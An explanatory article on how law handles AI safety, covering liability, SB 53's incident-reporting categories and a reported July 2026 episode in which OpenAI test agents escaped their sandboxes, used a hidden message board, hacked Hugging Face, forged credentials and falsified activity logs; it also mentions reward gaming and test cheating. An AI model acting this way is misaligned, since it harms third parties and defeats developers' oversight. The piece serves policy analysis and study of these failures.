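# How the law treats AI safety: the gap between technical risk and legal categories, and what it means for liability and regulation

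## What AI safety means, and what the law asks when something goes wrong

AI safety is the study and prevention of serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, including harm that nobody intended and harm that has not yet happened. The legal rules for dealing with harm are much older. They developed in response to broken promises, careless conduct, faulty goods and false statements, and they mostly apply after someone has suffered a loss. So a lawyer and a safety researcher can ask different questions about the same AI system, and sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

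Most of the legal ideas are easier to see in an accident with a gas boiler than in one with AI. A family buys a boiler and pays a fitter to install it. One night the relief valve sticks, the pressure climbs and the boiler bursts, wrecking the kitchen and burning a neighbour. An engineer chose the pressure at which the valve should open, and another engineer can take the valve apart afterwards to find out why it stayed shut, but nobody can do quite the same with an AI model.

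### How developers make a model, and what they cannot know about it

Developers train the models behind chatbots rather than writing them line by line like ordinary software. They build a large network of simple computing units, feed it enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and let an automatic procedure adjust the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by a large international team, describes the stages. The first round of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising others. Finally, they add other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter for harmful content, to make a system that people can use.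 An AI agent is a system that can plan, use tools and work through a long task with little human supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is the company that trains it.

No one at any stage writes down what the model will do in each situation, and the score that training improves is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, so the model's behaviour is hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

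Explaining a model's behaviour afterwards is also hard, because what it has learned is spread across billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Testing cannot establish how a model will behave in every case, since no set of tests covers everything users will try. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a measurable reliability threshold. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular kind of harmful behaviour.

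Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. The agent that ran past the coin was misaligned, though harmlessly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into deciding how a system ought to act and getting it to act that way. The paper describes results on the second, technical part as mixed so far. Systems perform more reliably in many tasks, but they still flatter users, yield to prompts that strip away their restrictions, and at times hide their own misalignment.

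Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They argue that for this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about the odds, so a legislator who wants to act on this risk has no agreed probability to work from. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem.

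An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers rely on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model, but models can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently in the two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, treats such behaviour as a major practical challenge to safety testing. An evaluation can accurately record how a model behaves during a test and still be a poor guide to how it will behave after release.

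A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a system from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring what it does. An especially important safeguard for agents is the sandbox, an isolated environment in which developers often test them. It limits their ability to affect the outside world, for example by blocking internet access or restricting access to files. Because no safeguard is perfectly reliable, developers tend to use several layers. Many also publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks.

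The last technical term is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Leading companies have in-house systems that are more capable than anything the public can use, and outsiders know little about them. Casper and Mindermann add that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so their own staff may struggle to check that oversight. Much of the law described below is also hard to apply to internal deployment, because there may be no sale, customer or user outside the company.

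### What follows when the boiler bursts

The family has a contract with the fitter, but the neighbour made no deal with anyone and has to turn to tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call contract the law of deals and tort the law of duties, which is a good rough guide. A fitter who breaks the contract normally owes the family money for the loss, and in purely commercial relationships the award generally includes no punishment.

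The most common tort is negligence, which means liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a short guide for members of the US Congress, divides it into four elements, and a claimant ordinarily has to prove all of them:

- Duty. The fitter must have owed the neighbour a duty of care. People and companies generally owe one to anyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm.
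- Breach. The fitter must have fallen below the standard of care, the level of precaution that a court expects of a reasonable person or company in the same place. Skipping the pressure test might be enough.
- Causation. The burn would not have happened without the fitter's lapse, and the link between the two must be reasonably direct, which usually means that the fitter could have foreseen that sort of injury.
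- Damage. The neighbour must have suffered an injury that the law recognises. Burns count. Courts are less willing to compensate purely financial loss, such as the takings of a café that had to close while the fire brigade blocked the street.

If the valve would have stuck even after a perfect pressure test, the neighbour loses the negligence claim, however careless the fitter was.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Its best-known form is product liability. The neighbour could sue the company that sold the boiler, and would have to show that the valve was defective (less safe than a product ought to be) when the company sold it and that the defect caused the burn. In principle, the company's care in making it would not matter. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes American product liability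 as a mixture of rules, some truly strict and some close to negligence, that varies from state to state.

It is also uncertain whether an AI model is a product. Earlier American case law was scant, and the most common answer seemed to be that software was not a product unless it came inside a physical one. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does treat software, including AI, as a product, and member states must write the directive into national law by December 2026, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

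A different form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Using a household boiler would almost certainly not qualify. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that training a frontier model might possibly qualify, but courts are slow to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous.

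The defendant in each of these claims is a person or a company. An AI system is not currently a legal actor with duties of its own, as Kolt and colleagues observe, so a claimant has to find a person or organisation behind it.

In England and the United States, judges developed most tort law case by case, and law made this way is called common law. It can apply to a new machine without new legislation, because the general duty of care already covers conduct that puts others at risk. But judges can develop it only when somebody sues, and most viable claims settle before judgment. Statutes, which legislatures enact, can change the rules of liability. They can also create advance regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs, such as duties to test, report or obtain approval. For example, a statute might require yearly inspections of every boiler.

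The two kinds of law affect each other. If the family ignored the inspection rule, a court would often treat that as strong evidence of negligence. Obeying the rule would usually not be a complete defence unless the legislature had made it one.

Suppose an inspector finds the valve stuck shut in March, months before any accident. If the law gives them the power, the inspector can order the family to turn the boiler off. The neighbour has no negligence claim yet, because there is no damage. Much AI safety research is about problems at this stage.

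### Three meanings of safety

People use the word "safety" for at least three concerns. Product safety means that a product should not injure its user or anyone nearby. A boiler should not burst, and a chatbot should not encourage a vulnerable person's plan for self-harm, which Casper and Mindermann record has happened. Security means that outsiders should not be able to break in. For an AI company, this means protection against cyberattacks and theft of the model. AI safety includes serious harm that comes from the system's own behaviour, even when the owner is honest, no outsider has broken in and the user has done nothing unusual.

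These categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues define the safety of an AI system to include any harm from misuse or malfunction, which covers much of product safety. One event can also fall under several categories. In a hypothetical case from 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as part of a test. The worm escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. The owners of the damaged machines have suffered a security breach and the developer has had a containment failure, but nobody bought a faulty product. Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

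Researchers and lawyers can seem to agree when they are using the same phrase for different risks. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean the side effects of AI spreading through society, such as labour market disruption. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

### Three degrees of legal recognition

AI safety can play a larger or smaller role in the law. Its smallest role is as evidence in an ordinary case. If the seller had advertised the boiler as pressure-tested, a log showing that nobody ran the test would help prove the statement false, and the judge would not need a theory of boiler safety to see why. An AI company's evaluation results could likewise serve as evidence in a dispute over what the company knew about its model or told its customers.

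AI safety can also help define what the general duty to take reasonable care requires. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a reasonable frontier developer would have tested for a particular behaviour or cut the test environment off from the internet. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, so what researchers and rival companies regard as good practice can in effect become part of what the law requires. This normally happens only after an injury and a lawsuit.

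The law recognizes AI safety most fully when a statute names and regulates it. Kolt and colleagues point to two existing examples, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Both refer to the risk that a frontier model engages in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Under such a statute, a company can have duties before anyone is hurt.

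A deeper degree is not always better, because a legislature can name a danger but define it badly, and a judge can decide a hard case correctly using only ordinary negligence law.

### The claim that the law understands AI safety poorly

Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability rules can deal adequately with harm from general-purpose AI. In July 2026, a group of English barristers, including Lavy and Munden, was more confident. According to the Law Gazette, their legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, presents the common law as well placed to deal with these harms, although gaps may open where a claimant has to prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. Kolt and colleagues also find a gap on the technical side, since alignment research has generally overlooked law.

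"Understand" could refer to people or to rules. Judges and officials may know too little about how models behave, partly because developers keep much of the evidence to themselves. Or they may be well informed, but the rules may give them no way to use what they know. Either problem would support the claim, but each would need a different remedy.

Evidence for the claim would include a court decision based on a technical mistake, such as the assumption that a developer can look up why a model acted as it did, as a programmer might find a faulty line of code. It would also include a statute whose definitions leave out failures that researchers have already documented, an injured person who lost because no legal category fitted the facts, or a serious danger that no public body had the power to examine. Evidence against the claim would include courts that used evaluation results sensibly, ordinary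 negligence claims that succeeded against the responsible company, and statutes that attach workable duties to risks such as loss of control.

A claimant's defeat is weak evidence on its own that the court misunderstood the technology. A judge may understand exactly how an agent escaped its sandbox and still dismiss the case because nobody suffered an injury that the law recognises. That may be a poor decision about what liability is for, but it need not come from ignorance. A court's hesitation is also weak evidence, because researchers often cannot explain why a model did what it did, and a court that admits the same uncertainty may have understood the science quite well.

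## The OpenAI incident of July 2026 and the state reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their contained environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By then, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws requiring frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. California officials concluded that their law did not cover this incident. Legislators wrote these laws with models that escape control in mind, so the officials' conclusion suggests that the law has not caught up with AI safety.

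### What the agents did, and who disclosed it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May. The company was training several research models that it did not plan to release, and for many of the training tasks it had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. Despite these restrictions, one agent left a note for others on a shared internal service on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the same service in early July did not realise that agents had been using it as a message board. Staff rebuilt the service, and testing continued.

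The test that led to the break-in was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to see the most its models could do. Those models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks caused most of what followed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents were on a new message board. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. METR found that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than hunting for test answers, as OpenAI had at first said.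 They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. Between 13 and 19 July, they also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

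Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role two days later. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

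METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices. The company limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact anything that was not already public. The review did not cover the training incidents in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the affair. The public therefore still relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of what it knew.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

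California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, lists four categories:

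- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or their alteration or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that turns "deceptive techniques" on its own developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

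Nobody was hurt in July, which rules out the first category whatever the agents did or did not do to any model's weights.

The second category depends on what the statute means by a catastrophic risk. Part of the definition fits the incident quite well, since it lists a cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But it covers these only where the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm from the break-in as limited, so on any ordinary reading a catastrophic risk had not materialised.

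Most people would probably place the July incident in the third category, loss of control. SB 53 does not define the phrase, and its meaning is open to dispute. The incident probably would not count in the strict sense used by Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it noticed them. The choice of definition does not change the result here, because this category also requires death or bodily injury.

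According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary on the bill, amendments near the end of its passage added the injury requirement to both loss of control and the theft of weights. Without it, OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on whether people had lost control of the agents, which is the right question to argue about. Injury is a strange trigger for a law meant to give early warning, because the state will probably hear about it anyway if an AI system kills someone.

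### Whether the fourth category fits

Only the fourth category can apply without an injury, and a developer has to report an incident only if it meets every part of that category. Arnold and Llerena examined the parts in July, when little was public, and some of their doubts look weaker now.

They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, because the agents had gotten past OpenAI's restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen information. They also thought the agents might simply have used every means available and hidden nothing. SB 53 does not define deception, and nobody outside the company could then tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they had done. METR's report largely answered that question. Agents researched ways to falsify the records of their activity, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a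 small scale.

The deception must also be aimed at the developer and meant to subvert its controls or monitoring. Tricking Hugging Face would not count. Falsifying a record that OpenAI relies on comes closer, although the company could reply that the agents were trying to fool a grader, not a security monitor. They got out of the sandbox by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deceptive. A better example may be from 13 July, when, according to OpenAI's own timeline, agents forged administrator credentials for an internal service. That event fell outside METR's investigation. Most people would readily say that an employee who did the same had deceived their employer.

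The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. ExploitGym's designers built it to measure hacking against a specified target, and Arnold and Llerena know of no sign that anyone planned for an attack on a real company. They conclude that the incident arguably meets this part of the legal test. The events of May and June meet it more clearly, because they happened during training and not in an evaluation.

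The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking makes the possible consequences of agents' actions more serious, but most improvements in AI capability do the same. A break-in with limited costs falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the statute requires only that the incident demonstrate an increased risk, and OpenAI itself has called the episode a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That view is hard to reconcile with a claim that the incident revealed nothing new about the danger. A court could still accept all of this and find the link to a catastrophe too remote.

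Based on the evidence now public, at least some of the agents' conduct probably meets the first parts of the definition, but whether it meets the last part is unresolved. A cautious developer would report the incident, though a less cautious one could make a credible legal argument for not reporting it.

METR drew its conclusions about falsified records from some 1,300 very long transcripts, using roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Under SB 53, a developer may need to do much of that work before it can tell whether it has anything to report. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is meant to produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require it beforehand.

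### California's answer

On 10 August two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In the quoted remark, Snow did not say which part of the definition was missing. METR published the best public evidence of deception, its findings on falsified records, 16 days after the hearing.

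A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and the office can enforce only the law that the legislature wrote. But it does not answer the critics' narrower complaint, which was about agents that had escaped their developer's control and attacked another business.

A report might not have made much difference. It only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state exempts these reports from public records requests, and its first annual summary, which will be anonymised, is not due until 2027. The public learned far more, and sooner, from OpenAI's voluntary statement of 21 July.

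The case for mandatory reporting rests on the incidents that companies do not disclose voluntarily. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

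Governor Gavin Newsom's office responded to such criticism by saying that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The statute requires a yearly review, but only of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies and models the law applies to. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the difficulty in July.

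### Would SB 1047 have caught it?

California had considered a tougher law two years earlier. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and maintain a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) adds that the bill would have clarified developers' liability for harm.

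Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". The bill covered models more advanced than any known at the time, and some technology executives called the idea science fiction. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that the bill might hold back innovation. He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

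The July incident has settled part of that argument. The model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to OpenAI's flagship, so it was the sort of model that SB 1047 singled out. It did escape from a test environment, though the mass deaths that the bill was meant to prevent remain hypothetical. Two of the letter's signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal.

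Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because several kinds of event could trigger it. The bill's final text gives this some support. It would have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" through, among other things, a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested or a critical failure of technical controls. The July incident fits both descriptions, and neither requires an injury or proof of deception.

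But under SB 1047, OpenAI would still have had to accept that the break-in increased the risk of a critical harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A similar condition makes SB 53's fourth category so hard to meet. Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have made a report more likely, but whether the law required one would still have been open to dispute.

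It is more doubtful that the bill would have prevented the attack. A kill switch helps only after someone notices a problem. The agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, but OpenAI began stopping the test only on 19 July, after its alert. Audits might have helped more. OpenAI says that its monitoring of models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations, and that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor could have found that gap if the company's own safety rules had required monitoring there, or if the auditor had thought to ask. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI claims only that with SB 1047 in place, the state could have started work earlier on mandatory audits and other precautions.

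### Changing what triggers a report

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Developers would still have to report deception or loss of control, but an event could require a report without involving either. The break-in at Hugging Face would easily qualify, and the first escapes onto the internet in May, which OpenAI did not describe publicly until August, probably would too.

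One worry is that regulators would receive too many reports. METR had reported a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One agent, told to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. That behaviour is unexpected and arguably deceptive, but an office that received a separate report for every such case could easily miss a serious one. Arnold and Llerena would match the reporting burden to the severity of the incident. Companies could cover most incidents in periodic reports, which they might aggregate and anonymise, and only the most severe would need an immediate response.

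This looks like a good trade as long as the forms stay short. An unnecessary report takes the developer a few paragraphs to write, whereas a missing one can leave the state unaware of a serious failure for months. Employing people in government who can read the reports and ask useful questions is the larger expense. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have expert staff and the power to investigate. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* goes further and treats the lack of guaranteed independent investigations as a separate gap. It notes that OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, whose rules do not require an outside investigation either.

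A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a developer that must report only what its own risk assessments find has a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum requirements for the assessments. METR acknowledged a similar problem with its own report, since it had to consider whether its findings might deter developers from inviting outsiders in again.

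Faster reporting also makes errors more likely. OpenAI's first statement referred to a "pre-release model", and a week later the company said it was a research prototype it had never intended to release. METR published its different account of what the agents were trying to do a month after that. A report within two days would have contained some of these mistakes. That is tolerable if the first report is only a brief notice and a fuller one follows. Arnold and Llerena suggest this two-step approach for cases where a rapid report would interfere with containing the incident.

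They also want more attention to unreleased models that developers use internally. SB 53's incident definition already applies to any frontier model, released or not, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. For an incident like the one in July, the main gap is therefore in the kinds of event the law covers, more than in the kinds of model. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the list of covered events by regulation as people learn which events matter. Under SB 53's reporting provisions, the Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own, but it cannot change the definition of an incident.

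On 21 August, OpenAI also called on California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposed trigger is conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The company had opposed SB 1047 and backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

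Those words closely fit the attack on Hugging Face but little else. They would exclude the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because no third party was involved. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another episode they would probably miss. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems. A reporting trigger based on unexpected behaviour would cover the visa applications, and one based on failed safeguards would cover the cluster takeover.

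As of early December 2026, California had not enacted any of these changes. Two laws that Newsom signed in September set standards for AI auditors but did not change the rules on incident reporting. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agencies' proposals, published two months later, would widen the duty to report and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks the same week, but the case does not change the reporting rules.

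Federal officials have also acted, though without a statute. A White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that it put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies published incident practices that month, but following them is voluntary.

In California, Governor Newsom's administration has drafted a bill. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that on 23 November Newsom asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. They can introduce new bills from 7 December. If they do not finish in time, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

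## The case that existing law is enough

The July incident is also a reason to distrust lists of reportable events, even improved ones. To write SB 53, legislators had to predict how a dangerous model would behave, and officials decided that the first large example did not fit the list. A judge in a negligence case doesn't need to make such a prediction. The judge asks whether the defendant took reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and that test can apply to a kind of failure that legislators did not anticipate.

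Judges have extended general rules to new things before. The modern English law of negligence grew out of a 1932 case in which a woman said she had found a snail in her ginger beer, and judges have since applied the same broad duty of care to machines that did not exist then. On this view, they can apply it to AI without a definition of AI safety. Expert witnesses can explain what a careful developer would have tested, and their evidence can change from case to case as the research does.

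A statute can lock in a wrong prediction about how technology will develop. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 introduced strict liability for self-driving vehicles, but it applies only to vehicles that a minister has listed. In its consultation response, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers complains that the list was still empty in February 2026, although cars that control their own steering and speed under a driver's supervision were already on British roads. Parliament had legislated for cars that need no supervision, but supervised ones arrived first. Extending the Act, as the association wants, would be one remedy, but supporters of the general law would reply that negligence covered those cars all along. Judges can adapt the general law when a suitable case reaches them, though that may take years.

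Another, more practical argument is that tort law will largely govern frontier AI for as long as advance regulation stays weak. The American legal scholar Ramakrishnan, who offers a "qualified defense" of negligence for the most general AI models, makes this observation.

### A definition without a threshold

The fullest version of this view is the legal statement on AI harms mentioned in the opening section. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics, published it on 7 July 2026. The taskforce is part of LawtechUK, a government-backed initiative, which lists Matthew Lavy and five other English barristers as the statement's authors. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce. Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, reduces the 130-page statement to three questions: when developers and other suppliers are liable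 for harm from AI, when users are, and when professionals are liable for failing to use it.

The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which on its own could include a thermostat. According to *AI liability*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the drafters trace the legal difficulties mainly to three features: the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the system's reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the output. A thermostat has none of these features. The drafters also mention long supply chains, the speed of the systems, harm spread over many people, and decisions that mix human and machine judgement.

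The three features are close to how safety researchers describe trained models, so the drafters seem to have understood the technology reasonably well. Their definition has no threshold for computing power or number of deaths, so no company can fall just below one. It covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model. This breadth matters little in a negligence case, because the court has to examine the particular system anyway, but it would be a flaw in a statute that imposed duties on everyone the definition covered.

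### Contracts and who can negotiate them

The drafters expect contracts to allocate most of the risk among the companies that supply data, train a general-purpose model, build an application on it, host it and use it. A contract can require a given level of accuracy, cap what a supplier pays, or include an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes their view that AI as a subject "poses no special difficulty" for contract law. That seems right, because a promise that a tool will find 95% of tumours is no harder to interpret than a promise that a valve will open at a certain pressure.

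Getting a supplier to make the promise is harder. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023) compared the terms of five developers of general-purpose AI. All five excluded most kinds of damages and limited their liability to $200 at most or to whatever the customer had paid. Many also had indemnity clauses that might require the customer to compensate the developer. Those terms are three years old, but the law firm Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, written about the taskforce's draft, still describes AI vendors as reluctant to offer detailed cover for what happens downstream.

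A&O Shearman calls the companies between model developers and customers the "squeezed middle". A business that builds a medical tool on someone else's model may have to accept liability to hospitals that it cannot pass back to the model's developer. English law restricts some exclusion clauses, and a business cannot use one to escape liability for negligently causing death or injury, but two businesses can still agree which of them will bear the cost. On this account, bargaining power decides much of the outcome, and the contracts do not help an injured person who did not sign them.

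### Negligence where there is no contract

People outside the contracts would mainly rely on negligence, and the drafters see "no conceptual reason" why it cannot apply. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is a careless developer of an application with a narrow purpose. In the drafters' example, the developer of software that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot.

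Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that because nobody can fully explain a trained model, they would also have a court examine the data the developer chose and the tests it ran on the outputs. A judge can assess both without knowing why the model produced a particular answer. But Mandagere adds that the claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it hard to predict how the system failed.

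The standard of care can rise without new legislation. The drafters suggest that a radiologist might one day be negligent for not using an AI system that is very good at finding tumours. The personal injury lawyers' association thought the example too simple, because a new tool becomes the required standard only after large studies and recommendations from medical bodies. Both are probably right, and their disagreement shows a drawback of flexible law, since a radiologist may learn from a court only years afterwards that the standard had already changed.

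On one view, a developer that sends out updates to fix risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care, which could discourage companies from fixing faults. A&O Shearman thinks this danger is small, because leaving a known fault unfixed makes both an accident and a finding of negligence more likely.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence, even when the employer itself did nothing wrong. This requires a person who has committed a wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person. If a factory owner's clerk carelessly sends an instruction that injures a worker, the owner is liable. If an AI agent sends the same instruction, the worker has to show that some other person was at fault or find a different legal route. The taskforce's draft identified no such route, but the final version adds one, the non-delegable duty, which an organisation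 still has after it hands the work to someone else. Employers owe this duty to their workers and hospitals owe it to their patients, so the factory worker may have a claim, though a passer-by hurt by the same instruction probably would not.

### A missed tumour, from patient to developer

The drafters use an example to show how these rules fit together. Suppose an NHS Trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The tool misses a tumour, the radiologist relies on it, and the patient's treatment starts too late.

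The patient could first argue that the radiologist was negligent. A court would ask whether a responsible body of radiologists would have done the same, and whether that practice stands up to logical analysis. If the tool had a good record and the radiologist used it properly, the answer to both questions may well be yes. In that case the radiologist was not negligent, so the Trust could not be vicariously liable for the radiologist's conduct. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) identifies cases where a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output as especially difficult for patients.

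The non-delegable duty gives the patient another claim, directly against the Trust. Diagnosis is an integral part of the care the Trust took on, so the Trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer for the defect. A&O Shearman reads the Statement as making the Trust potentially liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. This helps the patient a great deal, because they can sue without first working out which company in the supply chain caused the error.

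The patient still has to prove that the error made a difference, by showing what would probably have happened if the tool had worked. The drafters expect experts to run experiments on the system, and they suggest that a court could judge the patient's evidence generously if the defendant didn't keep the records it should have.

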